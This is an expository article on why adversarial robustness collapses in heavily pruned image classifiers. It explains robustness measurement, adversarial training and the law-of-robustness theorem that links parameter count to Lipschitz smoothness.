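# How many parameters robust learning needs, and why adversarial robustness collapses in very sparse networks

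## Pruning, adversarial robustness and the capacity explanation

A neural network that classifies images takes in an image's pixel values and returns a score for each class. The scores depend on a large number of values called weights or parameters, which training adjusts until the right class usually gets the highest score. A small, deliberately chosen change to an image, often too faint for a person to notice, can make an accurate network misclassify it. The altered image is called an adversarial example.

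Trained networks also contain many unnecessary weights. Pruning sets weights to zero, and *Lipschitz Constant Meets Condition Number* (Feng, Lin and colleagues, 2025) cites work that removed more than 90 percent of a network's connections with no discernible loss of accuracy. Special training can make a network resist adversarial examples, but heavy pruning often destroys this robustness while leaving ordinary accuracy largely intact. One explanation is a shortage of capacity, meaning the richness of the set of functions a network can represent, which is usually measured by parameter count. On this explanation, a robust classifier is a more complicated function than one that is only accurate, so a sparse network can have enough parameters to be accurate but too few to be robust.

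### Measuring robustness

Most of the experiments use CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 training and 10,000 test photographs in ten classes such as cat, ship and truck. Each image has 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, so the network receives it as a list $x$ of 3,072 numbers between 0 and 1. An attacker adds a perturbation $\delta$ to $x$, and a budget $\varepsilon$ limits the size of $\delta$.

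Of the several ways to measure the size of a change, the two most studied, according to RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust networks, are the $\ell_\infty$ and $\ell_2$ norms. The $\ell_\infty$ norm is the largest change to any single number in the list. The $\ell_2$ norm is the straight-line length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The usual limits on CIFAR-10 are 8/255 in $\ell_\infty$, about 3 percent of the full brightness range, and 0.5 in $\ell_2$. These limits allow different attacks, so a robustness figure means little without its norm and its $\varepsilon$. Changing every number by the full $\ell_\infty$ limit moves the image a distance of $\sqrt{3072} \times 8/255 \approx 1.74$, over three times the $\ell_2$ limit. But the $\ell_2$ limit lets an attacker change one number by 0.5, which the $\ell_\infty$ limit forbids.

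Clean accuracy is the share of unperturbed test images that a network classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly under a stated attack and perturbation size. On the RobustBench list, a network with ordinary training has a clean accuracy of 94.78 percent but a robust accuracy of 0.0 percent at a perturbation size of 8/255. The best entry in a copy of the list from April 2026 has a clean accuracy of 93.68 percent and a robust accuracy of 73.71 percent.

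Ideally, robust accuracy would count the images for which no perturbation within the budget succeeds. Nobody can search every perturbation, so a measured value is only an upper bound, as Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) point out in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*. A better attack may succeed where the known ones failed. The standard test is AutoAttack, an ensemble of four attacks, but even it can overestimate robustness. One RobustBench entry scored 75.28 percent under AutoAttack and 73.10 percent under an attack better suited to its design. The pruning literature has relied on weaker tests. When Piras, Pintor and colleagues (2024) re-evaluated published pruning methods with AutoAttack in *Adversarial Pruning*, one method's robust accuracy fell from the reported 49.3 percent to 42.9 percent.

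Robust accuracy probably can't reach 100 percent either. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) showed people the attacked images that had fooled their best network. From this small study, they estimated that humans would score around 90 percent. In roughly a tenth of cases, the perturbation had changed the picture so much that its original label no longer fitted.

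### Adversarial training

Ordinary training looks for weights $\theta$ that make the loss $L$, a measure of how wrong the outputs are, small on the training examples. Adversarial training looks for weights that make the loss small on the worst perturbation of each example. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put this as a minimum over a maximum. On a finite training set of $n$ images $x_i$ with labels $y_i$ it reads

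$$\min_{\theta} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \; \max_{\|\delta_i\| \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x_i + \delta_i, y_i).$$

The inner maximum is an attack on the current network. The trainer starts from a random perturbation, computes which direction of change in each pixel value raises the loss, takes a small step that way, and clips the result back inside the budget. Bartoldson and colleagues use ten such steps of 2/255 each. The outer minimum is then an ordinary training step on the perturbed images. Because that step changes the network, the trainer has to compute new perturbations for each iteration, which therefore takes about nine times as much computation as a normal one.

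Adversarial training also lowers clean accuracy. The wide network that Mądry and colleagues used on CIFAR-10 reached 95.2 percent with ordinary training. With adversarial training, it reached 87.3 percent clean accuracy and 45.8 percent robust accuracy. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 96 robust CIFAR-10 networks with ordinarily trained ones of the same or a closely related architecture. The robust networks' clean accuracy was 7.6 points lower on average.

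The formula covers only training images, but published accuracies are nearly always for test images, and in adversarial training the two accuracies can differ greatly. *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (Rice, Wong and Kolter, 2020) reports that robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 test images peaked at 56.8 percent and dropped to 48.6 percent by the end of training, while the loss on attacked training images kept falling. A network with too few parameters should have trouble fitting even its training set under attack. If it fits the training set but fails on new images, something other than a lack of parameters is at least partly responsible.

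### Pruning

A mask is a list of zeros and ones, one per weight, that records which weights survive pruning. If the dense network has $p$ weights $\theta$ and the mask is $m$, the pruned network uses $\theta \odot m$, the product entry by entry. Sparsity is the fraction of weights set to zero, and $s$ is the number of surviving weights. Percentages of sparsity are easy to misread, because the interesting range is squeezed into the last few points. Here is the arithmetic for a network of 10 million weights, set against the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10:

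| Sparsity | Surviving weights $s$ | Weights per training image |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10,000,000 | 200 |
| 90% | 1,000,000 | 20 |
| 99% | 100,000 | 2 |
| 99.9% | 10,000 | 0.2 |

The move from 99 to 99.9 percent looks like a rounding matter and is a tenfold cut.

Pruning methods differ in what they remove. Unstructured pruning sets individual weights to zero anywhere in the network. Structured pruning removes whole channels or filters, the groups of weights that together compute one feature of the image. This leaves a smaller ordinary network that runs faster on any hardware, whereas the scattered zeros from unstructured pruning need special support to save time. Unstructured pruning usually preserves more accuracy at the same sparsity, and most work on robustness uses it.

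A second choice is when to prune. According to *A Survey on Deep Neural Network Pruning* (Cheng, Zhang and Shi, 2023), the most common order is to train a dense network, prune it, and then usually retrain the remaining weights. Other methods prune during training, often adding new weights elsewhere to replace those removed, or choose which weights to keep before any training. The "lottery ticket" procedure trains a dense network, prunes it, resets the remaining weights to their initial values and retrains them. Cheng and colleagues class it as pruning after training and Piras and colleagues as pruning before, so results grouped by category may not be comparable across papers.

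Pruning methods also differ in how they choose which weights to remove. The simplest rule removes the weights closest to zero, on the assumption that they influence the output least. Methods designed for robustness more often score each weight by its effect on the adversarial loss. One can apply either rule once or in rounds, with retraining in between. Removing a fifth of the remaining weights each time, for example, brings a network to 89 percent sparsity after ten rounds. Finally, one can prune every layer by the same percentage or let the percentage vary. Uniform pruning can leave small layers with very few weights. A first layer of 64 filters, each 3 by 3 pixels over three colours, has 1,728 weights and keeps only one or two of them at 99.9 percent sparsity. This is close to layer collapse, in which a layer loses so many weights that the path from input to output breaks.

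Two methods that Piras and colleagues tested show how much these choices matter. Both removed 99 percent of the weights from the same robust ResNet-18, which started with 81.3 percent clean and 49.5 percent robust accuracy. PwoA, which retrains the pruned network to imitate the dense one, ended at 76.3 percent clean and 29.0 percent robust accuracy, a loss of 5 points and more than 20 points respectively. HARP, which optimises how much to remove from each layer and retrains adversarially, ended at 83.1 percent clean and 45.5 percent robust accuracy. The capacity explanation predicts the pattern seen with PwoA, but the HARP result shows that 99 percent sparsity does not by itself produce it.

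### Why robustness might need more parameters

Two blue points lie in a plane at (0, 0) and (4, 0), and a red point lies at (2, 1). A horizontal line at height 0.5 separates the colours. If an attacker can shift each coordinate by up to 0.8, each point can move anywhere within a square with sides of 1.6, and a robust classifier has to give the whole square one colour. The squares don't overlap, so a robust classifier exists. But the blue squares reach up to height 0.8 and the red square, which lies between them, reaches down to 0.2, so no straight line can separate the red square from both blue ones. The boundary has to bend, for example into a V that dips between the blue squares and passes under the red one.

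A straight line is enough for budgets below 0.5. Between 0.5 and 1 only a bent boundary works, and above 1 the squares overlap, so no boundary works. A line in the plane takes three parameters, two coefficients and an offset, while a network needs hidden units, and so more weights, to bend the boundary. Mądry and colleagues used a similar picture with more points to argue that robust classification takes a larger network. They also reported that small networks that could learn the task under ordinary training sometimes assigned every image to one class when trained against a strong attack.

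Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness May Be at Odds With Simplicity*, proved a version of this idea for an artificial task. The label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$, and each of $n$ coordinates equals $y$ with probability 0.51 and $-y$ otherwise. Taking the sign of the sum of the coordinates classifies inputs very accurately when $n$ is large. With $n = 100{,}000$, the sum averages 2,000 in the right direction, with a standard deviation of about 316. But an attacker who may shift each coordinate by 1/2 can move the sum by 50,000. Nakkiran proved that every linear classifier is vulnerable on at least a fixed share of inputs, however large $n$ is. Rounding each coordinate to the nearer of $+1$ and $-1$ before adding undoes the attack completely, and takes only one extra operation per coordinate.

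In a second construction, robustness requires exponentially more capacity. One coordinate contains a weak signal of the answer, and the others encode the answer in a form that takes enormous computation to extract. An ordinary classifier uses the weak signal, but an attacker can erase it, so a robust classifier must do the computation. These constructions show that a capacity gap between accuracy and robustness is possible, not that photographs behave like either task. A much more general result, the law of robustness, applies to fitting noisy data. Under this law, a fit that varies slowly with its input needs far more parameters than what *A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates* (2026) calls "interpolation alone".

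Papers disagree about whether networks need more complicated boundaries. *Exact Count of Boundary Pieces of ReLU Classifiers* (2023) treats adversarial examples as a sign of overfitting, with boundaries already too complicated and too close to almost all the training points. *How benign is benign overfitting?* (2020) argues that the boundaries are too simple. In a small experiment in that paper, three networks with ordinary training had much simpler boundaries than a nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the label of the closest training point, and were far less robust. Both views are compatible with the three-point example, where a complicated boundary can be robust, like the V, or fragile, if it winds past each point at close range. Extra bends help only in the right places, so capacity can be necessary for robustness without being enough.

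Applying the argument to pruning requires a further claim, which Piras and colleagues state directly, that a complicated boundary is harder to keep when fewer parameters remain. This is plausible, but the evidence is mixed. *Pruning Cannot Hurt Robustness* (2025) cites evidence that lottery tickets at up to about 96 percent sparsity can beat the dense network on adversarial accuracy, and *On the Interaction of Compressibility and Adversarial Robustness* (2025) reports that studies disagree on whether compression helps or harms robustness.

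### Rival explanations and the evidence that could separate them

Several things besides a lack of capacity could make robustness rare or cause it to disappear under pruning. Robust learning may need more training examples than ordinary learning, or more computation, in which case a robust network of the given size could exist but training would fail to find it. Salvatore and colleagues argue that the set of inputs a network confidently assigns to a class has thousands of dimensions, while the set of natural images of that class has about 20, so every image lies close to the network's set for every class. Feng and colleagues argue that extreme pruning leaves weight matrices ill-conditioned, meaning that they stretch some directions far more than others, and that this outweighs the smoothing effect of moderate sparsity. Pruning may also leave the remaining weights in the wrong layers.

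These causes can act together, and each kind of evidence tests them differently. A proof can establish that no network below a certain size can be robust, however it is trained, but only for data that meet the proof's assumptions. Training dense networks of increasing size shows whether adding parameters improves robustness in practice, but it can't quite isolate capacity, since larger networks may also be easier to train. Measurements on pruned networks show the sparsity at which robust accuracy collapses, but pruning changes the number of weights, their layout and their conditioning together. Comparing a pruned network with a small dense one of equal parameter count removes the difference in the number of weights. The most direct test of a cause other than capacity is to repair it, for instance by moving surviving weights between layers while keeping $s$ fixed. If robust accuracy recovers,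 a shortage of parameters cannot have caused the part of the loss that was recovered.

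## The theorem that smooth fitting needs many parameters

Robust accuracy is hard to prove things about, so the main theorem on how many parameters robustness takes uses a simpler measure, the Lipschitz constant. For a function $f$ that turns a list of $d$ numbers into a single number, this is the largest ratio of change in output to change in input:

$$\mathrm{Lip}(f) = \sup_{x \neq x'} \frac{|f(x) - f(x')|}{\|x - x'\|}.$$

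The double bars stand for straight-line length, the $\ell_2$ norm, and a small Lipschitz constant means a smooth function. Suppose the labels are $+1$ and $-1$ and the sign of $f(x)$ is the predicted class. If $f(x) = 1$, an attacker has to lower the output by at least 1 to change the class, which takes a perturbation of length at least $1/\mathrm{Lip}(f)$. A Lipschitz constant of 1 therefore rules out every attack shorter than 1, while a constant of 10 rules out only attacks shorter than 0.1. A function with a large Lipschitz constant can still be robust, because it may be steep only far from real images.

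### The conjecture for two-layer networks

Bubeck, Li and Nagaraj (2020), in *A law of robustness for two-layers neural networks*, asked how steep a small network has to be if it fits its training data. Their networks have one hidden layer of $k$ neurons:

$$f(x) = \sum_{\ell=1}^{k} a_\ell \, \psi(w_\ell \cdot x + b_\ell).$$

Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the inputs, adds an offset and applies a fixed function $\psi$, called the activation. A common choice is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Each neuron has $d$ input weights, an offset and an output weight, so a network with $k$ neurons has $k(d+2)$ parameters, or roughly $kd$.

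The training set consists of $n$ random points on the unit sphere in $d$ dimensions, and a coin toss gives each point the label $+1$ or $-1$. There is no pattern to learn, so a network can only memorise. Bubeck, Li and Nagaraj conjectured that, with high probability, every network of this form that fits all $n$ labels satisfies

$$\mathrm{Lip}(f) \ge c \sqrt{n/k}$$

for some constant $c > 0$, whatever the size of its weights.

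Memorising alone takes about $n/d$ neurons, according to results going back to 1988 that Bubeck and colleagues cite. At that size, the conjectured lower bound on the Lipschitz constant is of order $\sqrt{d}$. The bound falls to a constant at about $n$ neurons, one per training example. So a smooth fit would need $d$ times as many neurons as memorising alone, or about $nd$ parameters instead of $n$. A second conjecture was that networks of every size in between can achieve this bound up to a constant factor.

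The large end of this range is easy to construct. If $n$ grows no faster than a power of $d$, random points on the sphere lie far apart with high probability, so the caps $x_i \cdot x \ge 0.9$ around the training points $x_i$ do not overlap. The neuron $10\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_i \cdot x - 0.9)$ equals 1 at $x_i$, equals 0 outside its cap and has a slope of at most 10. The sum of these neurons, each given the sign of its example's label, therefore fits the training set with a Lipschitz constant of 10. Bubeck and colleagues also built smaller networks by using each neuron to fit $n/k$ examples with the same label. The Lipschitz constant of these networks grows like $n/k$, with an extra logarithmic factor, which is worse than the conjectured $\sqrt{n/k}$.

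The lower bound was harder to prove. The 2020 paper proves it when $n$ is about as large as $d$, and for polynomial activations in a case where the network is barely large enough to fit the data. It also proves a weaker version for all $n$ that replaces the Lipschitz constant with a cruder quantity computed from the sizes of the weights. That quantity is never smaller than the Lipschitz constant, so a lower bound on it doesn't imply a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant.

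The rest of the support was experimental. Bubeck and colleagues trained ReLU networks on 10,000 examples with random labels, in dimensions from 10 to 5,000, and recorded the largest gradient among those at 1,000 random points. As the dimension rose, this gradient stayed roughly constant in networks with one neuron per example but grew in proportion to $\sqrt{d}$ in networks with $10n/d$ neurons. These figures may understate the Lipschitz constant, because a sample of points can miss the steepest place, but both trends match the predictions.

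### Noise level and isoperimetry

*A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry* (Bubeck and Sellke, 2021; journal version 2023) replaces two-layer networks with almost any class of functions that has $p$ parameters, and allows labels that are only partly random. Its theorem depends on two properties of the data.

The first is the noise level, the part of the variation in the labels that the inputs do not determine. If $g(x) = \mathbb{E}[y \mid x]$ is the average label at the input $x$, the noise level is

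$$\sigma^2 = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(y \mid x)\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[(y - g(x))^2\big].$$

If the labels are $\pm 1$ and a random error flips each one with probability $q$, the noise level is $\sigma^2 = 4q(1-q)$. It reaches its maximum of 1 at $q = 1/2$, when the labels are coin tosses. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (Wu, Huang and Zhang, 2023) cites an estimate that about 3.3 percent of the data in the most-cited datasets is inaccurate or mislabelled. If those errors were random flips of $\pm 1$ labels, $\sigma^2$ would be about 0.13.

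Even $g$, the best possible predictor, has a mean squared error of about $\sigma^2$ on the training set. A function whose training error is $\sigma^2 - \varepsilon$ has therefore fitted some of the noise, and $\varepsilon$ measures how much. (This $\varepsilon$ is unrelated to the attacker's budget.) An exact fit has $\varepsilon = \sigma^2$. The theorem needs some noise, because without it the class could contain $g$ itself, which would fit the data exactly and might be both smooth and very simple.

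The second property, isoperimetry, concerns the inputs. A distribution on $\mathbb{R}^d$ satisfies $c$-isoperimetry if, for every bounded function $f$ with Lipschitz constant at most $L$ and every $t \ge 0$,

$$\Pr\big[\,|f(x) - \mathbb{E} f| \ge t\,\big] \le 2 \exp\left(-\frac{d t^2}{2 c L^2}\right).$$

In other words, a smooth function takes nearly the same value on almost all of the data, typically within about $L/\sqrt{d}$ of its mean. For example, a Gaussian distribution whose $d$ coordinates each have variance $1/d$ has $c = 1$, and the function that returns the first coordinate has a Lipschitz constant of 1. In 100 dimensions, the probability that this function differs from its mean by 0.5 or more is at most $2e^{-12.5}$, or about 7 in a million. In 1,000 dimensions, the bound is about $10^{-54}$.

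Uniform distributions on spheres and cubes also satisfy isoperimetry, once scaled to a fixed size. A distribution made of two tight clusters far apart does not, because a smooth function can equal $+1$ on one cluster and $-1$ on the other, and is then never close to its mean of zero. The theorem also covers mixtures in which each cluster satisfies isoperimetry separately, which matters because photographs of different kinds of object could well form such clusters.

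### Statement of the theorem

The data are $n$ pairs $(x_i, y_i)$ drawn independently from one distribution, with $x_i$ in $\mathbb{R}^d$ and $y_i$ between $-1$ and 1. The margin $\varepsilon$ and the failure probability $\delta$ are fixed numbers between 0 and 1. Bubeck and Sellke make four assumptions.

1. Each function $f_w$ in the class has a parameter vector $w$ with $p$ entries. These vectors lie in a set of diameter at most $W$, and moving $w$ by a distance $r$ changes the output by at most $Jr$ at every input.
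2. The inputs come from a mixture of $m$ distributions that each satisfy $c$-isoperimetry, with $10^4\, m \log(8m/\delta) \le n\varepsilon^2$.
3. The noise level $\sigma^2$ is greater than zero.
4. The dimension satisfies $d \ge C_1 c L^2 \sigma^2/\varepsilon^2$, where $L$ is the Lipschitz constant that the theorem is to rule out and $C_1$ is an absolute constant.

Then, with probability at least $1 - \delta$, every function in the class with a training error of at most $\sigma^2 - \varepsilon$ satisfies

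$$\mathrm{Lip}(f) \ge \frac{\varepsilon}{\sigma\sqrt{C_2 c}} \sqrt{\frac{nd}{p \log(1 + 60WJ/\varepsilon) + \log(4/\delta)}},$$

where $C_2$ is another absolute constant. Without the constants and logarithms, the floor is

$$\mathrm{Lip}(f) \gtrsim \frac{\varepsilon}{\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}}.$$

The bound holds for all functions in the class at once, so no training method, including adversarial training, can produce a smoother fit than the bound allows.

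The fourth assumption is milder than it looks, because with $L$ set to the floor, it only requires $p$ times the logarithm to be at least of order $n$. Dropping it weakens the factor $\varepsilon/\sigma$ to $\varepsilon$, the form Bubeck and Sellke gave in the 2021 conference version. The difference is large when there is little noise. For an exact fit with $\sigma = 0.1$, the factor is 0.1 with the assumption and 0.01 without it.

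Noise also affects how many parameters a smooth fit needs. Solving the simplified bound for $p$ shows that an exact fit with Lipschitz constant $L$ needs at least about $\sigma^2 nd/L^2$ parameters. With $L = 1$, this minimum is about $nd$ for coin-toss labels and about an eighth of $nd$ at a noise level of $\sigma^2 = 0.13$.

As an invented example, take 10,000 examples in 100 dimensions with coin-toss labels and an exact fit, so that $\varepsilon = \sigma = 1$ and $nd$ is a million. With all constants and logarithms set to 1, the floor is $\sqrt{1{,}000{,}000/p}$:

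| Parameters $p$ | Parameters per example | Floor on $\mathrm{Lip}(f)$ | Longest attack that such a Lipschitz constant rules out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 | 10 | 0.1 |
| 40,000 | 4 | 5 | 0.2 |
| 250,000 | 25 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 1,000,000 | 100 | 1 | 1 |

Halving the lower bound on the Lipschitz constant takes four times as many parameters. Past a million parameters, the formula gives values below 1, which add no information because an exact fit must have a Lipschitz constant of at least 1 anyway. Its output has to change by 2 between examples with opposite labels, and points on the unit sphere are at most 2 apart.

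The real constants are much less favourable than 1. *A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates* proves a version with explicit constants, where the factor in front of the square root is $\varepsilon/512$ for $c = 1$. With that factor, the guaranteed floor at 10,000 parameters drops from 10 to below 0.02, which is lower than the floor already guaranteed by the distances between the points. With ten clusters and $\delta = 0.1$, the condition on mixtures requires more than 600,000 examples even for $\varepsilon$ close to 1, and CIFAR-10 has 50,000. The paper does not claim that its constants are the best possible, and Bubeck and Sellke call their own comparison of $nd$ with real image networks highly speculative. The theorem establishes how the floor scales with $n$, $d$ and $p$, but it doesn't give a usable number for a particular network.

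### Which networks the theorem covers

Deep networks satisfy the first assumption as long as their weights are bounded. A weight reused in many places, as in convolutional networks, counts as one parameter. In a network with $D$ layers, the effect of changing an early weight can grow at every later layer, and Bubeck and Sellke's bound on $J$ grows like the $D$-th power of a quantity at least as large as $p$. The logarithm of $J$ is then proportional to $D$, and the floor becomes $\sqrt{nd/(Dp)}$, up to further logarithms. For ten layers and a million parameters, the logarithm is at least 138, which lowers the floor by a factor of about 12. The dependence on depth almost disappears if the product of the layers' norms, a standard upper bound on the network's Lipschitz constant, stays moderate. Bubeck and Sellke also prove a variant for sparse parameter vectors, in which the number of nonzero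 entries replaces $p$, with an extra logarithmic factor.

The theorem has to limit the size of the parameters, because a single real number can hold an unlimited amount of information. One could list all Lipschitz functions on a bounded region, up to a small error, and use one enormous parameter to give a function's position in the list. This class has $p = 1$ and contains a smooth fit to any training set that has one. The limit $W$ can be large, though, because it appears only inside a logarithm, so weights that grow like a power of $n$ and $d$ weaken the bound only slightly.

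For a two-layer network, $p$ is about $kd$, so $\sqrt{nd/p}$ becomes the $\sqrt{n/k}$ of the 2020 conjecture. The conjecture allows weights of any size, however, so the theorem did not settle it. *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights* (Shmalo, 2026) proves it up to a logarithmic factor for ReLU and every other continuous piecewise-linear activation. Removing the logarithm is still an open problem, as is the case of general activations outside certain ranges of width and dimension.

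The theorem measures fit by squared error, which treats labels as numbers, but image classifiers choose among classes. *The Price of Robustness* (2026) derives a similar law for classifiers, again requiring on the order of $nd$ parameters.

### The proof

Bubeck and Sellke's argument starts from what it takes to fit noise. Write $z_i = y_i - g(x_i)$ for the noise in the $i$-th label. Substituting $y_i = g(x_i) + z_i$ into the training error and expanding the square gives

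$$\frac1n \sum_{i=1}^n (y_i - f(x_i))^2 = \frac1n \sum_{i=1}^n z_i^2 + \frac1n \sum_{i=1}^n (g(x_i) - f(x_i))^2 + \frac2n \sum_{i=1}^n z_i\, g(x_i) - \frac2n \sum_{i=1}^n z_i f(x_i).$$

For large $n$, the first term on the right is close to $\sigma^2$. The second can't be negative. The third is close to zero, because $g$ does not depend on the noise and the noise averages to zero at every input. Only the last term can bring the total down to $\sigma^2 - \varepsilon$. After leaving some room for chance variation in the first and third terms, Bubeck and Sellke conclude that

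$$\frac1n \sum_{i=1}^n z_i f(x_i) \ge \frac{\varepsilon}{4},$$

except with probability at most $2e^{-n\varepsilon^2/512}$. So $f$ has to correlate with the noise, which means that its output tends to be high where the noise raised the label and low where the noise lowered it.

Now fix one function $f$ with Lipschitz constant $L$ before drawing the data. Such a function can match the noise only by luck. Isoperimetry implies that $f(x_i)$ equals the mean $\mathbb{E}f$ plus a deviation of order $L/\sqrt{d}$. The mean contributes almost nothing to the sum, since it multiplies noise that averages out. That leaves $n$ products of noise and deviation, each with mean zero and a typical size of $\sigma L/\sqrt{d}$. Their average is typically about $\sigma L/\sqrt{nd}$, far below $\varepsilon$ when $n$ and $d$ are large. The chance that it nevertheless reaches $\varepsilon/8$ falls off like the tail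 of a bell curve, and is at most about

$$\exp\left(-\frac{\varepsilon^2 nd}{C c L^2 \sigma^2}\right)$$

for a constant $C$.

A given function with $L = 1$ is extremely unlikely to fit coin-toss labels exactly at 10,000 Gaussian inputs in 100 dimensions. It would have to equal $+1$ at about half of the inputs and $-1$ at the other half, and at least one of these values is at least 1 away from the function's mean. By isoperimetry, the probability of a deviation that large at a single input is at most $2e^{-50}$, or about $4 \times 10^{-22}$. This has to happen independently at about 5,000 inputs, so the probability that the function fits the data is at most about $10^{-107{,}000}$. With $L = 10$, the same inequality gives a bound of $2e^{-1/2}$, which is more than 1 and so rules nothing out. This is why the floor on $L$ does not rise beyond order $\sqrt{d}$.

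One of the $N$ functions in a class might fit by chance. By a union bound, the probability that at least one does is at most $N$ times the bound for a single function. Ignoring constants and the dependence on $\varepsilon$ and $\sigma$, the logarithm of that product is $\log N - nd/L^2$. Unless $L$ is at least of order $\sqrt{nd/\log N}$, this logarithm is a large negative number, so the probability of a fit is tiny.

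A class with continuous parameters contains infinitely many functions, so the last step replaces it with a finite subset called a net. Bubeck and Sellke take all parameter vectors whose functions have a Lipschitz constant of at most $L$, and choose finitely many of them so that each of the others lies within $\varepsilon/(8J)$ of a chosen one. By the first assumption, the outputs of two such neighbours differ by at most $\varepsilon/8$ at every input. If a function with Lipschitz constant at most $L$ fits the data with margin $\varepsilon$, its neighbour in the net fits with margin $\varepsilon/2$. It is therefore enough to rule out that any function in the net fits with margin $\varepsilon/2$.

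The parameter count enters through the size of the net. Just as ten settings for each of $p$ parameters make $10^p$ combinations, the net has at most $(1 + 60WJ/\varepsilon)^p$ members. The logarithm of this bound is $p$ times a factor that grows slowly with $WJ/\varepsilon$. Substituting this logarithm for $\log N$ gives the theorem.

Suppose each parameter has ten possible settings, a number chosen arbitrarily for illustration. A class with 10,000 parameters then has $10^{10{,}000}$ functions, each with a chance of at most $10^{-107{,}000}$ of fitting the data with $L = 1$, so by the union bound a smooth fit is almost impossible. A class with a million parameters has $10^{1{,}000{,}000}$ functions, and the union bound no longer rules out a smooth fit.

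The factor $d$ in the theorem comes entirely from isoperimetry. Wu and colleagues show that for an arbitrary distribution on a bounded region, the corresponding inequality has no $d$ in the exponent, so the rest of the proof gives a lower bound of only $\sqrt{n/p}$.

### Why the bound is nearly tight

A better proof could not raise the floor by much, because some classes of functions nearly reach it. Bubeck and Sellke place a bump on each training point and add the bumps up:

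$$f(x) = \sum_{i=1}^n y_i \, h(\|x - x_i\|).$$

Here $h$ is a fixed smooth function with $h(0) = 1$ that falls to zero at distance 1. If all the training points are at least 1 apart, every other point's bump is zero at $x_i$, so $f(x_i) = y_i$ exactly. Random points on a sphere are this far apart with high probability if $n$ grows no faster than a power of $d$. With 10,000 points in 100 dimensions, a typical pair is about 1.41 apart, and even the closest of the 50 million pairs are about 1 apart. If each bump falls to zero over slightly less than half this smallest distance, no two bumps overlap and each has a slope of about 2.

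Specifying this function takes the $d$ coordinates and the label of each training point, for a total of $n(d+1)$ parameters, or 1,010,000 in the example. The theorem requires on the order of $nd$ parameters for a constant Lipschitz constant, so the two counts agree up to constants and logarithms.

With fewer parameters, one can store fewer coordinates per point. Choose a subspace of dimension $\tilde d = p/n$ before seeing the data, project every point onto it and build the bumps there. Because the subspace is fixed, it costs no parameters, and the function needs only about $n\tilde d = p$ numbers. The price is that projection brings the points closer together, by a factor of about $\sqrt{\tilde d/d}$, so the bumps have to be narrower and steeper. The Lipschitz constant rises to the order of

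$$\sqrt{d/\tilde d} = \sqrt{nd/p},$$

which is the floor in the theorem. In the example, keeping 25 of the 100 dimensions takes about 250,000 parameters and halves the typical distance between points, which doubles the slope. The table shows the same doubling of the floor between a million and 250,000 parameters.

The projected dimension $\tilde d$ can't fall below the order of $\log n$, which is about 9 for 10,000 points, because some pairs of points would then land almost on top of each other. Within that limit, the construction stays close to the floor from slightly more than $n$ parameters up to $nd$. This proves only that some class with $p$ parameters comes close to the floor. A sum of bumps is not a standard image network, and a given architecture may need a larger Lipschitz constant, or more parameters, than the theorem requires.

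### Two thresholds, n and nd

Fitting below the noise level takes many parameters even if the function may be as steep as it likes. The proof is the one above without isoperimetry. A fixed function with values between $-1$ and 1 matches the noise by luck with probability at most about $e^{-Cn\varepsilon^2}$ for some constant $C$, and the class must contain enough functions to make up for this. *A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates* works out the constants, building on an observation by Wu and colleagues. A fit with margin $\varepsilon$ requires

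$$p \log\left(\frac{48WJ}{\varepsilon}\right) + \log\left(\frac{16}{\delta}\right) > \frac{n\varepsilon^2}{1024},$$

except with a probability that shrinks exponentially in $n\varepsilon^2$. For a fixed margin, the number of parameters must therefore be at least of order $n$, up to the logarithm. This agrees with the classical rule that solving $n$ equations takes $n$ unknowns.

Fitting the noise at all takes about $n$ parameters, and fitting it smoothly takes about $nd$. In the example, these thresholds are 10,000 and a million. A network with 100,000 parameters may be able to memorise all 10,000 labels, but any exact fit has a Lipschitz constant of at least about 3, again ignoring constant factors. In this sense, a network can have enough capacity to fit its data but too little to be robust. Training error alone would not distinguish the 100,000-parameter network from one with ten times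 as many parameters.

Wu and colleagues stress that having enough parameters to pass the second threshold is necessary for a smooth fit but not sufficient, and a network with far more than $nd$ parameters can still be as steep as a small one. If the underlying function $g$ is smooth and simple, a network below both thresholds can learn it, reach a training error of about $\sigma^2$ and stay smooth. Bubeck and Sellke note that stopping training at the noise level might avoid the need for a large model. In support, they cite experiments by Rice, Wong and Kolter in which robust accuracy on test images peaked well before training ended.

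## How far the theorem reaches, and what it leaves unproved

We don't know whether photographs satisfy isoperimetry. Without isoperimetry, the lower bound of Wu and colleagues, which holds in any norm, is only of order $\varepsilon\sqrt{n/p}$ and falls to a constant at about $n$ parameters. They therefore suggest that $n$ parameters may be enough for smooth interpolation on general data, and mention in support that a network with a million parameters can fit CIFAR-10 robustly.

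The bound isn't evidence for that suggestion. It has to hold for every distribution, including those that require $nd$ parameters, so a low value doesn't show that a smooth fit exists for any particular distribution. The CIFAR-10 example is better evidence, but how to interpret it depends on what counts as the dimension.

### Which dimension counts

A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers, which puts $nd$ at about 150 million. But neighbouring pixels usually have similar values, so photographs vary in far fewer than 3,072 directions. The number of directions in which they vary is called their effective dimension. Bubeck and Sellke point out that if the data lie on a surface with enough positive curvature inside pixel space, the law holds with the dimension of the surface in place of $d$. Nobody has shown that photographs lie on such a surface. If they do, and the surface has about 20 dimensions,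 the CIFAR-10 threshold is about a million parameters. A network with 10 million weights would then be far above the threshold, although it is far below 150 million.

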